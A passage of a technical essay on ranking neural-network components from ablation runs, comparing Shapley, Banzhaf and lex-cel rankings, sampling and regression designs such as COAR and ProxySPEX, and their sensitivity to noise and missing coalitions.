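If the comparisons come from measured scores, with f(S, T) = v(S) − v(T) for every two coalitions in D, then F(S) is proportional to v(S) minus the average of the measured values. Ranking by the Banzhaf value of F is therefore the same as ranking by the value sum after subtracting that average from each measured value. This treats an unmeasured coalition as having the average value, which is more sensible than treating it as worth 0, but it reverses the order in the example of Simpson's paradox.

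Comparisons between the batches cause that reversal. If the researcher compares coalitions only within their own batch, pooling adds the two comparison functions. Semivalues are linear, so the components' scores add too, the ranking is always consistent, and component 1 stays ahead. This restriction makes sense when the batches differ mainly in something else, such as the number of heads left on, but it discards any real evidence in the comparisons between batches.

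Bubboloni and Moretti also consider indirect evidence: if S beats T and T beats U, that counts in favor of S over U. Their net-flow game counts how many separate chains of wins lead from one coalition to another, and their net-Schulze game uses the strongest chain. In a three-player example, direct comparisons give all three players the same Banzhaf value, while the net-flow game gives them 2, 1 and −1. If every two coalitions have the same total number of comparisons, direct comparisons and net flow give the same ranking. Chains add information mainly when many comparisons are missing.

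### Any weights give a consistent sum

*Linear symmetric rankings for TU-games* (Hernández-Lamoneda and Sanchez-Sanchez, 2018) covers a family of rankings that includes Shapley and Banzhaf. A TU-game, or transferable utility game, assigns each coalition a single number. Each ranking in the family is a value sum with one free weight for each coalition size below n, as in Housman's linear and symmetric rules, so choosing one for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small means choosing 143 weights.

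The value sum is consistent for every choice of these weights, so consistency gives no reason to prefer the Shapley weights, the Banzhaf weights or any others. The Shapley and Banzhaf rankings can order two components differently only if coalitions of some sizes favour one component and coalitions of other sizes favour the other. Consistency allows either order when batches disagree.

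## Which subsets ablation experiments evaluate

Consistency leaves open how much weight each coalition size should have. In practice, researchers set these weights, often unintentionally, by choosing which ablations to run. The table lists the common designs for a model with n components. The run counts exclude the intact and fully ablated models.

| Design | Runs | CP comparisons per pair | Balanced? | What the score estimates |
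|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one component at a time | n | one, with all the others intact | yes | the loss from a single removal |
| Remove k components in sequence | about kn | up to k | no | the loss given earlier removals |
| Sample M orders of switching on | up to M(n − 1) | few, mostly at the extreme sizes | if each order is also run in reverse | the Shapley value |
| Run M random subsets and fit a linear model | M | almost none | only on average, unless the researcher enforces it | depends on the subset sizes |
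| Use gradients | no ablations | none | does not apply | roughly the loss from a single removal |

### Removing components one at a time or in sequence

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) argue in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* that single-ablation scores can't be Shapley values except in degenerate cases. They split a component's Shapley value into 1/n of its single-ablation effect and a term from all the smaller coalitions, and this term is almost never zero.

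If each component adds a fixed amount to the score whatever else is intact, ablating it alone lowers the score by that amount. Its Shapley value is the same, because it is a weighted average of what the component adds to different subsets. Single ablations therefore give the exact Shapley ranking when components don't interact, and can give a wrong ranking only when they do.

Greedy removal takes some interactions into account. The researcher ablates each component alone, permanently removes the one whose ablation does the most damage, then repeats the test on the remaining components with that one missing. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method as a baseline for the 1,024 attention heads of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and gives 5,120 as the number of runs needed to pick five heads. Each round adds one CP comparison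 for every pair of heads still intact, so removed heads are in no further comparisons.

In the three-component example, greedy removal takes out component 1 first. It then runs {2} and {3}, which both score 7, but never runs {1}. Component 1 would also rank first under the Shapley value if {1} scored more than 4, but {1} scores 0, so component 1 ranks last.

Pruning usually works in the opposite order, starting with the component whose removal lowers the score least. Components 2 and 3 tie in the first round, so suppose the researcher removes 3. From {1, 2}, removing component 1 leaves a score of 7 and removing component 2 leaves 0, so component 1 goes next. The resulting ranking is 2, 1, 3, so greedy pruning violates symmetry by ranking components 2 and 3 differently even though they are interchangeable.

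### Sampling orders

The Shapley value averages a component's gain over all orders of switching the components on, so the obvious estimate averages over a random sample of those orders. Each order takes n − 1 new runs and gives one gain for every component.

A single order contains one coalition of each size, so it has no CP comparisons. In the example, the order 2, 1, 3 gives component 2 a gain of 7, component 1 a gain of 3 and component 3 a gain of 0. The gains of components 2 and 3 are equal only when averaged over many orders.

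With more orders, CP comparisons appear mostly between coalitions that have just one component on or just one off. The estimate doesn't need these comparisons, because each component's average gain approaches its Shapley value without them. But it is noisier without them, because the values of S and S ∪ {i, j} cancel only on average in a sample, while they cancel completely in the exact difference between the Shapley values of i and j. To compare one particular pair, a researcher can make these terms cancel exactly by running each order a second time with i and j swapped.

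Switching components on in a single order is also unbalanced, because the first component is intact in every run and the last is ablated in every run. Adding the runs from the reverse order fixes this, because they are the complements of the original runs.

If one component has a higher average gain than another in each of two batches of complete orders, it also has a higher average in the pooled data, because every component gets one gain per order.

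Errors that two components share cancel when they are compared, so the chance of ranking i and j wrongly depends on σ_ij, the standard deviation of the difference between their gains in the same order. Kolpaczki and colleagues use a normal approximation. If i has the higher Shapley value and the number of sampled orders M is large, the chance is about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{M}\,(\phi_i-\phi_j)}{\sigma_{ij}}\right)$$

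where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose σ_ij is 0.1 and the Shapley values differ by 0.01. Getting the chance of error down to 5% takes about 271 orders, which is roughly 39,000 runs for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. If the values differ by only 0.001, it takes a hundred times as many.

When only the top k components matter, Kolpaczki and colleagues add up these chances over every pair with one component in the true top k and one outside it. The sample finds the true top k with probability at least 1 minus this total. They also use a more forgiving measure of error, the smallest ε such that every chosen component's Shapley value is at most ε below the k-th highest and every rejected component's is at most ε above it. Under this measure, picking the wrong one of two heads with nearly equal Shapley values adds almost no error.

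### Two applications of sampled orders

In 2020, Ghorbani and Zou used sampled orders to score the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. They reduced the number of runs in two ways. First, they switched filters off along each order only until accuracy fell below a threshold, and counted the gains from the remaining filters as zero. Second, they treated the search for the top 100 filters as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best slot machines with as few pulls as possible. The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each filter's score, samples only the filters whose interval still contains the 100th-highest score, and stops when none are left.

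On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, the bandit method needed fewer than 10,000 samples for most filters, compared with about 100,000 for plain sampling. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988. In Inception-v3, removing the top ten filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38% and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters did not change it.

*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea, under the name multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, to the language model Mixtral 8x7B. Each of the model's 32 layers has eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router picks two of them for each token. Dixit and colleagues treated the 256 experts as the players and sampled 1,000 orders, which contain up to 255,000 different coalitions. The analysis took just under nine days on one GPU.

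They scored the experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities. One expert in the first layer was important for all three tasks. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer made little difference.

They then used the arithmetic ranking to choose which experts to remove while the model solved GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which it normally scores about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered the score by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-ranked one. Removing the top 40 reduced it to zero. These tests support the broad division into important and unimportant experts, but they don't check the order of neighbours in the ranking. With 1,000 orders, each expert's score has a standard error of about 3% of the standard deviation of its gains, so close neighbours could easily be in the wrong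 order.

### What a fitted linear model estimates

A researcher can also run random coalitions, instead of following orderings of the components, and fit a linear model to the results. The model predicts the value of a coalition T as a constant b plus a coefficient x_k for each component k in T, and the coefficients serve as scores. Which value they estimate, such as Shapley or Banzhaf, depends on how much weight coalitions of each size get.

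Suppose a coalition of size m has weight w(m), either because the researcher draws it with that probability or because the fit counts it that heavily. With enough runs, least squares chooses b and the coefficients to minimise

$$\sum_{T} w(|T|)\Bigl(b+\sum_{k\in T}x_k-v(T)\Bigr)^2$$

At the minimum, the weighted errors over all coalitions that contain i add up to zero, and so do those over all coalitions that contain j. When we subtract one sum from the other, the coalitions that contain both cancel. The rest pair up as S ∪ {i} and S ∪ {j}, and the predictions for each pair differ by exactly x_i − x_j. So

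$$x_i-x_j=\frac{\sum_{S} w(|S|+1)\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr)}{\sum_{S} w(|S|+1)}$$

where S ranges over the coalitions that contain neither i nor j. The fitted model therefore ranks components by a weighted average of CP differences, even if no two of the sampled coalitions form a CP comparison.

| How the researcher draws or weights coalitions | Comparisons that count | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
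| Keep each component with probability 1/2 | all, equally | Banzhaf |
| Keep each component with probability p | mostly those with a share p of the others intact | weighted Banzhaf |
| Keep exactly m components | only those with m − 1 others intact | average CP difference at that size |
| Kernel SHAP weights | every size, with equal total weight | Shapley |

When each component stays on with probability p, the comparison at S has weight $p^{|S|}(1-p)^{n-2-|S|}$. In the three-component example, the coefficient of component 1 minus that of component 2 is −7(1 − p) + 3p = 10p − 7. At p = 1/2 this is −2, the difference between their Banzhaf values, but when p is above 0.7, component 1 ranks first. So two teams that fit the same linear model to the same network can get opposite rankings because one ablates half of the components in each run and the other ablates a tenth.

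Averaging 10p − 7 over p from 0 to 1 gives −2 again, which is also the difference between the Shapley values. The average always equals this difference, because averaging the weights above over p gives the Shapley weights.

Kernel SHAP, an estimator in the SHAP software, gets the Shapley value from a single regression. Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, give its weight for a coalition of size m as

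$$w(m)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{m}\,m\,(n-m)}$$

This is 1/n times the Shapley weight of a CP comparison between coalitions of size m, so the formula for x_i − x_j becomes φ_i − φ_j. Kernel SHAP also forces the coefficients to add up to v(N) − v(∅), which makes the scores efficient but doesn't affect their order.

Anyone who keeps each component with probability 1/2 and fits a linear model is estimating Banzhaf values, even if they don't call them that. Zhang and colleagues list no Banzhaf method for model components, and the only game-theoretic method they list is Neuron Shapley.

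### Component attribution by regression

The best-known use of this approach on model components is component attribution via regression (COAR), which Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) introduced in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They applied it to three image classifiers, ablating a fixed share of the components in every run.

| Model | Components | Runs | Share ablated in each run |
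|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 50,000 | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 100,000 | 5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 rows of weights | 200,000 | 5% |

Each ResNet-50 filter is off in about 5,000 runs, compared with one run in a single-ablation design. COAR's coefficients predicted the results of new random ablations of the same size with a correlation of 0.65. Single ablations, the best of the alternatives that Shah and colleagues tried, reached 0.34. The test favours COAR slightly because COAR was fitted on the same kind of coalition, but its lead over single ablations doesn't depend heavily on this. For ResNet-18, COAR's correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.68 when Shah and colleagues ablated 15% of the filters instead of 10%.

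Shah and colleagues also used the scores to edit the models. Ablating eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters cut its accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without lowering its overall accuracy.

COAR's ranking is neither a Shapley nor a Banzhaf ranking. Every ResNet-50 run keeps 21,584 filters, so the ranking uses only CP comparisons between subsets of that size. These comparisons have 1/22,719 of the total weight under the Shapley value and almost none under the Banzhaf value.

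### Pooling regressions

A fitted linear model has one advantage over the value sum and the value average. Adding a constant to every run changes only b, and the fit takes into account which other components were on. But the ranking still isn't consistent, as eight runs of a three-component model show:

| Batch | Results | Coefficient of 1 | Coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | {2} and {2, 3} score 10; {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3} score 11 | 1 | 0 |
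| Second | the empty coalition and {3} score 0; {1} and {1, 2} score 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | all eight | 1 | 5 |

Component 1 ranks first in both batches, and the linear model fits each batch perfectly. Component 2 ranks first in the pooled data because most of its runs are in the high-scoring first batch. This is another instance of Simpson's paradox. The pooled coefficients are exact Banzhaf values because no coalition is missing.

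The reversal can't happen if each component, and each pair of components, is intact in the same share of runs in both batches, because the pooled coefficients are then weighted averages of the batch coefficients, with the same weights for every component. Matching these shares is a stricter condition than balance, which concerns only single components. Large random batches from the same design nearly meet it.

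### Missing at random and missing by design

Determining the order of two heads with certainty can require running more than half of their CP comparisons, measured by weight. Random sampling needs far fewer runs but gives the correct order only with high probability.

Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, and i's Shapley value is higher than j's by d. The researcher draws M coalitions, with probabilities equal to their Shapley weights, and runs each one twice, once with i added and once with j added. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, the chance of getting the order wrong is at most exp(−Md²/2). If d is 0.05, about 2,400 draws, or 4,800 runs, bring the chance of an error below 5%. The bound doesn't depend on the number of components, so the same number of runs is enough for 20 heads or 20,000.

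This works because every coalition that matters had a known chance of being drawn. The coalitions without a value are missing at random, and the measured ones represent them. The chances don't have to match the Shapley weights, because the researcher can correct for the difference by dividing each result by the probability of drawing its coalition. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) analyses an estimator of this type that uses every run to score every component. If the researcher draws each coalition size equally often, the variance of a Shapley estimate is at most proportional to log n divided by the number of runs.

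A coalition is missing by design if the researcher's procedure can never produce it. More runs of the same procedure then make the scores more precise but don't bring them closer to the Shapley or Banzhaf values. In the three-component example, the design allows only the three single ablations, so running all of them leaves no sampling error, yet component 1 still ranks first.

COAR runs only coalitions of one fixed size. This is reasonable because COAR is meant to predict the effect of ablating a small share of the model, but 200,000 more runs would not turn its scores into Shapley values.

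Ghorbani and Zou miss some coalitions because they sample orders at random, and others because their cutoff excludes most small coalitions and treats the differences in performance between them as zero. Their confidence intervals cover only the sampling error. If a small group of filters still worked well after a larger one had failed, sampling more orders would not reveal it.

### From error bounds to rankings

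Musco and Witter give one of the few guarantees for a regression estimate with a limited number of runs. Their method, Leverage SHAP, picks a random size between 1 and n − 1, then a random coalition of that size. It also runs each coalition's complement, which balances the evaluated set. It then corrects the weights so that the regression still estimates the Shapley value. In their experiments, which scored input features, the error was about half that of the SHAP library's optimised Kernel SHAP.

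They prove that a number of runs proportional to n log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) is enough to bring the regression's total squared error within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, with probability 1 − δ. This is a statement about how well the linear model fits, not about the order of the components, but it does imply something about the order. Let R be the smallest possible total squared error under the Kernel SHAP weights. The squared errors of the estimated Shapley values then add up to at most εnR, so any two components whose Shapley values differ by more than

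$$\sqrt{2\,\varepsilon\, n R}$$

come out in the right order.

For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, suppose the best linear model is typically off by 0.1. Setting ε to 0.01 guarantees the order of any two heads whose Shapley values differ by more than about 0.047, but not of heads whose values are closer. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 289,000 runs, multiplied by an unknown constant. R is also unknown unless every coalition is run.

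A better model of v reduces the sampling error. Thies and colleagues fit decision trees to the measured coalitions and calculate the trees' exact Shapley or Banzhaf values. They then use the same runs to estimate the corresponding values for the trees' prediction errors, and add these to the trees' values. This correction reliably improved the scores of single players, and their method, ProxySHAP, had lower errors than earlier methods across 54 datasets. They measured errors in scores, not rankings, and the players were mostly input features.

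### Fewer runs than components

Ordinary regression needs more runs than components, but Bair and colleagues used only 100 to 400 runs for Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. They applied compressed sensing, which recovers a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. They fitted the linear model with the Lasso, a form of regression that penalises the size of coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero.

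In theory, if only k of n coefficients are non-zero and the score is linear, a number of runs proportional to k log(n/k) is enough. For five heads out of 1,024, k log(n/k) is about 27. Bair and colleagues use this as informal motivation, since heads interact and the regression treats their interactions as noise.

They compared two ways of choosing which heads to ablate in each run. In one, each head is ablated independently with a fixed probability. In the other, each head is ablated in about the same number of runs, which makes the evaluated set nearly balanced. The table gives the drop in task accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating the five heads that each method picked.

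| Task | Greedy removal, 5,120 runs | Single ablations, 1,024 runs | Independent subsets | Balanced subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 55.4 | 47.9 | 39.5 (200 runs) | 48.4 (100 runs) |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 9.4 (200 runs) | 16.0 (200 runs) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (400 runs) | 85.4 (200 runs) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 28.3 (100 runs) | 34.5 (100 runs) |

Balanced subsets did at least as well as independent ones on every task, without needing more runs. Greedy removal did best, as one would expect, because it picks heads by how much damage removing them together causes, which is what the test measures.

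Even so, the method doesn't rank heads reliably. On the maths task, with 100 runs, it identified on average half of the top two heads from the single ablations and a third of the top five. With 300 runs, these shares rose to 67% and 53%. Bair and colleagues explain the low overlap by noting that two heads account for most of the damage, so the rest of the top five hardly matter. The two designs also weight different CP comparisons, so they might disagree even with unlimited runs. The Lasso also gives most heads a coefficient of zero, which leaves nearly all of the ranking tied.

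Other methods keep the interactions and assume that only a few of them are large. They write v as a sum of Fourier terms, one for each set of components T. The coefficient F(T) measures how much the score depends on whether an odd or even number of the components in T is intact. *SPEX* (2025) uses a sparse Fourier transform to look for the large coefficients, which takes about 20,000 runs for 100 input features. It leaves the theoretical analysis of its algorithm to future work.

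*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal et al., 2025) cuts the number of runs needed by a factor of about ten. When a large set of features has a strong interaction, its subsets usually do too. Decision trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, learn this pattern well, so *ProxySPEX* fits such trees to the runs and computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. The trees do worse when a large set has a strong interaction but its subsets don't.

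Their formulas show how the two values use interactions. Component i's Banzhaf value is −2F({i}), a single coefficient. Its Shapley value is

$$\phi_i=-2\sum_{T\ni i,\;|T|\ \text{odd}}\frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

Missing an interaction among three components can therefore change the Shapley ranking but not the Banzhaf ranking. Interactions between pairs affect neither ranking, although they can matter a great deal when deciding which heads to prune together.

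Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, using 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. They took three layers at a time, which together have 96 heads, and evaluated 5,000 random subsets of those heads in about two and a half hours. They used the fitted model to decide which heads to keep. The pruned models were more accurate on new questions than models pruned using the Lasso or by picking the best of 5,000 random subsets of the same size.

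The heads in the other 29 layers stayed on throughout. The design therefore excludes coalitions that switch off heads in distant layers together, and heads from different groups of layers are never compared in the same game. Bair and colleagues used 500 runs to apply ProxySPEX to one such group and 300 runs to apply their own method to all 1,024 heads. Ablating the five heads chosen by either method lowered the maths score by about 41 points.

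### Scores without ablation runs

Even one run per component is too many for the 239,616 MLP neurons of Gemma 2 2B. Attribution patching instead estimates each ablation's effect from a gradient, which measures how fast the model's output changes when a component's output changes slightly. The estimate is the gradient multiplied by the change that the ablation would make to the component's output. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the components.

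Gradient methods that approximate single-ablation scores evaluate only one coalition, the intact model. Like the scores they approximate, they miss interactions between components, and they add error because the output doesn't change linearly between the intact model and the ablated one. Shah and colleagues included a gradient method of this kind among their alternatives to COAR, and on ResNet-50 it predicted the results of new ablations less well than actual single ablations did.

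More recent methods follow the model's structure more closely. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from the output for the correct token and calculates how much each head and neuron pushes the model towards that token, both directly and through later layers. This takes one forward and one backward pass, however many components there are. To make this possible, the method treats attention patterns and neuron activations as fixed or approximately linear, even though an ablation would disturb them.

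Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) score the attention heads of a classifier that detects prompt injection, which is text written to hijack a language model. A head's score is how far it pushes the output towards one of the two answers, multiplied by its share of the model's internal signal. To check the scores, they ablated six heads at a time. Removing the six heads with the highest scores on correctly detected attacks lowered the F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, by 0.014. Removing six heads chosen by the push alone lowered it by 0.009. For harmless prompts, the push alone gave the larger drop, 0.015 compared with 0.009 for the full score. Each check evaluates a single coalition, so it measures the effect of the six heads as a group and can't establish whether any one of them should rank above another.

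## Do the axioms lead to better rankings? Experiments and objections

Lex-cel and the Shapley value each satisfy reasonable axioms, but they can rank the same components in opposite orders. One way to choose between them is to test both on a practical task. Gourvès and colleagues did this for feature selection, which aims to find a few of a model's inputs that are enough for good predictions.

### Lex-cel and SHAP at feature selection

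Before running any experiments, Gourvès and colleagues compared the axioms. They show that when every coalition has a value, lex-cel is the only ranking rule that satisfies these four:

- Symmetry.
- Strict desirability: i ranks above j if it does at least as well in every CP comparison and better in at least one.
- Coalitional anonymity: only the positions of the coalitions that contain exactly one of i and j matter, not their sizes or their other members.
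- Independence of the worst set.

The Shapley value satisfies the first two as well, so the choice depends on the others. They argue for ignoring coalition size because nobody has fixed in advance how many features to select. That argument doesn't apply to a researcher who has already decided to keep exactly ten heads.

In their experiments, the game is different for each data point x. To evaluate a coalition S, they keep the features in S at their values in x, perturb the others, and measure how far the model's prediction f moves. Gourvès and colleagues define the value as

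$$v(S) = -\sum_{p} |f(x_p) - f(x)|$$

where each $x_p$ is a perturbed copy of x. The highest possible value is 0, which the full set of features always reaches. The measure is about staying close to the model's own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

The experiment ranked the features for each data point with lex-cel and with SHAP. For every possible k, it held the top k features fixed, perturbed the rest 1,000 times and averaged the results. The score was F1 for classification and mean squared error for regression.

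Lex-cel did better in the vast majority of the experiments, especially in regression. It at least matched SHAP when k was small and consistently beat it when k was larger. Gourvès and colleagues attribute this to lower redundancy, because the features lex-cel selected were less correlated with each other.

They used eight public datasets with 7 to 15 features. The table gives run times for four of them, in an unstated unit.

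| Dataset | Features | Exact lex-cel | Lex-cel from single removals | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raisin | 7 | 4.7 | 0.6 | 59.0 |
| Abalone | 8 | 42.9 | 2.9 | 482.3 |
| Bike | 13 | 287.0 | 0.7 | 587.1 |
| Cervical | 15 | 1,325.0 | 1.0 | 707.8 |

Exact lex-cel was faster than SHAP on every dataset except the one with 15 features. The raisin and cervical datasets have about the same number of data points, but exact lex-cel took 282 times as long on the cervical data, which has 256 times as many coalitions. If runtime keeps growing with the number of coalitions, exact lex-cel could never rank 144 heads.

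The cheap version uses only the coalitions with one feature missing. If $M_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$ is the loss from removing feature i, its score is

$$M_i + \frac{1}{n}\Bigl(v(N) - \sum_j M_j\Bigr)$$

The second term is the same for every feature, so this ranking matches the ranking by single removals. It did somewhat worse than exact lex-cel but better than SHAP, and it ran about 100 to 1,200 times faster than SHAP. On this task, then, perturbing one feature at a time gave better selections than averaging over coalitions of every size.

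The fast and exact versions of lex-cel must agree if v is monotone and no two single removals tie. Since the exact version did better, at least one of these conditions probably failed, perhaps only because of noise in the sampled perturbations.

### How far the comparison carries over to ablation

The evidence is thin. The three-page abstract describes the results in words, without scores or error bars, and doesn't name the prediction models. A longer version, *Feature selection with a lexicographic social ranking method*, appeared in 2026. According to Fritz and Moretti, it studies monotone coalitional rankings without ties to make lex-cel easier to compute.

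The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking rule, because lex-cel used every coalition while Kernel SHAP estimates its scores from a sample of them. Some of SHAP's errors on the larger datasets may therefore come from sampling rather than from the Shapley value.

The test also suits lex-cel. Fixing the top k features and perturbing the others measures nearly the same thing as v for that set of k features, and lex-cel ranks features higher when they belong to high-value sets. Under the conditions of the single-removal shortcut, lex-cel is certain to win at k = n − 1, because the feature it ranks last is the one whose removal does the least damage. This fits the finding that its lead was more consistent for larger k.

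Features enter a model in parallel, so perturbing one leaves the others unchanged. Ablating an internal component such as an attention head, however, changes what every later layer receives and may alter how later heads behave. Zhang and colleagues include no social ranking method in their 2025 table of representative component attribution methods. The case for using lex-cel on ablated components therefore rests on its axioms and on an analogy with features.

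### Choosing a small set that still works

The three-component example is a version of one in *Shapley values for feature selection* (Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen, 2021), which uses toy counterexamples to argue that the Shapley axioms may work against feature selection. A researcher who keeps the top two components under the Shapley value keeps 2 and 3, which score 7 together. Under lex-cel, the researcher keeps 1 and either of the others, which score 10 together. But if only one component can stay, the Shapley choice scores 7 and the lex-cel choice scores 0.

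With four components, lex-cel can also fail when there are two slots. Suppose a model scores 7 points if component 1 or 2 is intact, with no bonus for both, and components 3 and 4 each add 1 point to any coalition. The Shapley values are 3.5, 3.5, 1 and 1. Lex-cel ranks 3 and 4 first because every coalition that reaches the top score of 9 contains both of them. The table breaks ties in favour of the lower-numbered component.

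| Components kept | Lex-cel choice | Score | Shapley choice | Score | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Two | 3 and 4 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Three | 1, 3 and 4 | 9 | 1, 2 and 3 | 8 | 9 |

Ranking components by Shapley value wastes a slot on the second copy of a function the model already has, but ranking them by lex-cel can leave out both copies, which is much worse here.

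The order 1, 3, 4, 2 gives the best choice at every size, but it separates components 1 and 2, which are interchangeable. No ranking that ties 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 can guarantee the best choice at every size. The obstacle is symmetry, which both lex-cel and the Shapley value satisfy, so replacing one rule with the other won't remove it. Greedy pruning breaks symmetry and finds an order that gives the best choice at every size in this example. Ranking all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by greedy pruning would take about 10,400 runs.

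In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) treat methods that return one best coalition separately from methods that give every feature a score. Symmetry is a weaker condition for methods that return a coalition: if i and j are interchangeable and a best coalition contains i but not j, then replacing i with j must give another best coalition. For any null player, at least one best coalition must exclude it. They find no equivalent of efficiency or additivity, and the remaining properties don't single out one method, so Shapley's theorem has no counterpart for selection.

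A possible compromise is to compute Shapley scores first and deal with redundancy afterwards. *GRASP* (2026), a method for medical prediction, uses a tree model to calculate SHAP scores for groups of features. It then fits a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes whole groups of coefficients to zero. *GRASP* performed at least comparably to SHAP, the Lasso and deep learning methods, and selected small sets of features.

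Shapley rankings can also pick working subsets of components without such a step, if the network's performance depends mainly on a few of them. Dixit and colleagues trained small networks with 200 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, some with regularisation (a penalty on large weights) and some without.

| Neurons removed | With regularisation | Without regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| The top 40 | accuracy fell to chance | accuracy fell to 50% |
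| The bottom 160 | no effect | slight loss |

In the regularised networks, the 40 highest-ranked neurons were enough on their own, so splitting credit among redundant parts isn't always a serious problem in practice. Fewer than 40 might also have been enough, since some of them may duplicate each other. Ranking neurons by the average size of their weights takes less computation, but it would not always have worked. In an unregularised network with about 50 neurons, weight size had almost no correlation with Shapley value.

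### Whether performance scores can be added

Critics object to additivity more than to any other axiom. *Feature Importance* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect importance to be additive when features interact. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) similarly argues that efficiency, which forces the scores to add up to the total, may distort them when features are correlated.

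Gourvès and colleagues illustrate the problem by splitting the three-component example into two games. In the first, the model scores 3 points if component 1 is intact together with component 2 or 3. In the second, it scores 7 points if component 2 or 3 is intact.

| Game | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, worth 3 points | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second, worth 7 points | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
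| Sum | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Component 1 has the highest Shapley value in the first game and the lowest in the second. They see no compelling reason to add up such opposite roles.

There is a good reason to add games when v counts correct answers. Suppose three of a test's ten questions need component 1 together with 2 or 3, and the other seven need only 2 or 3. Each of the two games then covers one group of questions, and their sum is the number of correct answers on the whole test. This also answers the question in *Feature Importance* of what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. Here a value of 4 means that, when components are switched on in a random order, switching on this one adds four correct answers on average.

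The argument works for any measure that is an average over test cases, such as accuracy or log-probability, but not for F1, because the F1 score of a test is not the average of the F1 scores of its parts.

Even where adding makes sense, the ranking depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a questions need component 1 together with 2 or 3, and b questions need only 2 or 3. Component 1 then has a Shapley value of 2a/3, and the others have a/6 + b/2 each, so Shapley ranks component 1 first only if a is greater than b. Lex-cel ranks it first whenever a is at least 1, even if b is a thousand. I suspect most people who rank heads would find a thousand to one too extreme, though someone who needs every correct answer might not.

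Critics who reject additivity can no longer rely on Shapley's theorem to single out the Shapley value. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that symmetry, the null player condition and additivity are all necessary, because for any two of them, some other way of dividing the total satisfies both but not the third. However, Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is also the only one that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and strong monotonicity, without assuming additivity. Someone who wants scores but rejects the Shapley value therefore also has to reject at least one of these three conditions.

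Kumar and colleagues also object that scores depend on what counts as a player. They take a model with features A and B and add a feature C that always equals B. The new model makes the same predictions, but the scores of both A and B change.

The ranking can change too. Suppose A always adds 4 points and B always adds 7, so B ranks first. If we add C, which can do everything B does, the Shapley values of B and C are 3.5 each, which puts A first. The Banzhaf values are the same here, so they also reverse the order. Lex-cel reverses it too. Without C it ranks B first, because {B} scores more than {A}, but with C it ranks A first, because A is in all three of the best coalitions and B is in only two.

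A researcher can avoid this by merging duplicates into one component, but has to find them first. Ablating every pair of heads in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 runs, and some functions may have three or more copies.

### Measurement noise

Because lex-cel ignores margins, a tiny error can decide a comparison. In the earlier example, the score is 1 if component i or j is intact and 0 otherwise, and lex-cel ranks component k, which does nothing, last. Adding a small independent error to every score would leave no two coalitions exactly tied.

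Lex-cel ranks i above k if the best coalition containing exactly one of them contains i. Three such coalitions have a true score of 1: {i}, {i, j} and {j, k}. Each is equally likely to have the largest upward error, so the useless component k ranks above i with probability 1/3. Smaller errors don't change this probability as long as they still break the ties.

Let a be the number of tied top coalitions that contain i but not k, and b the number that contain k but not i. When noise breaks the ties, i ranks above k with probability a/(a + b). This probability is about 99% if a is 500 and b is 5, but only 52% if a is 260 and b is 240.

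Shapley and Banzhaf rankings are less sensitive because they average over many runs. Suppose a researcher runs all 1,024 coalitions of ten components, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ. The resulting error in the difference between two components has these standard deviations:

| What decides the order | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|
| One coalition for each component, as in single ablations | 1.41σ |
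| Shapley difference | 0.24σ |
| Banzhaf difference | 0.09σ |

The Banzhaf value's advantage over the Shapley value agrees with Wang and Jia's findings on training data, where measurements are noisier than in ablation. If an ablation study tests every coalition on the same questions, many of the errors also cancel because all coalitions share them. With a small sample of runs, sampling error will often matter more than measurement noise.

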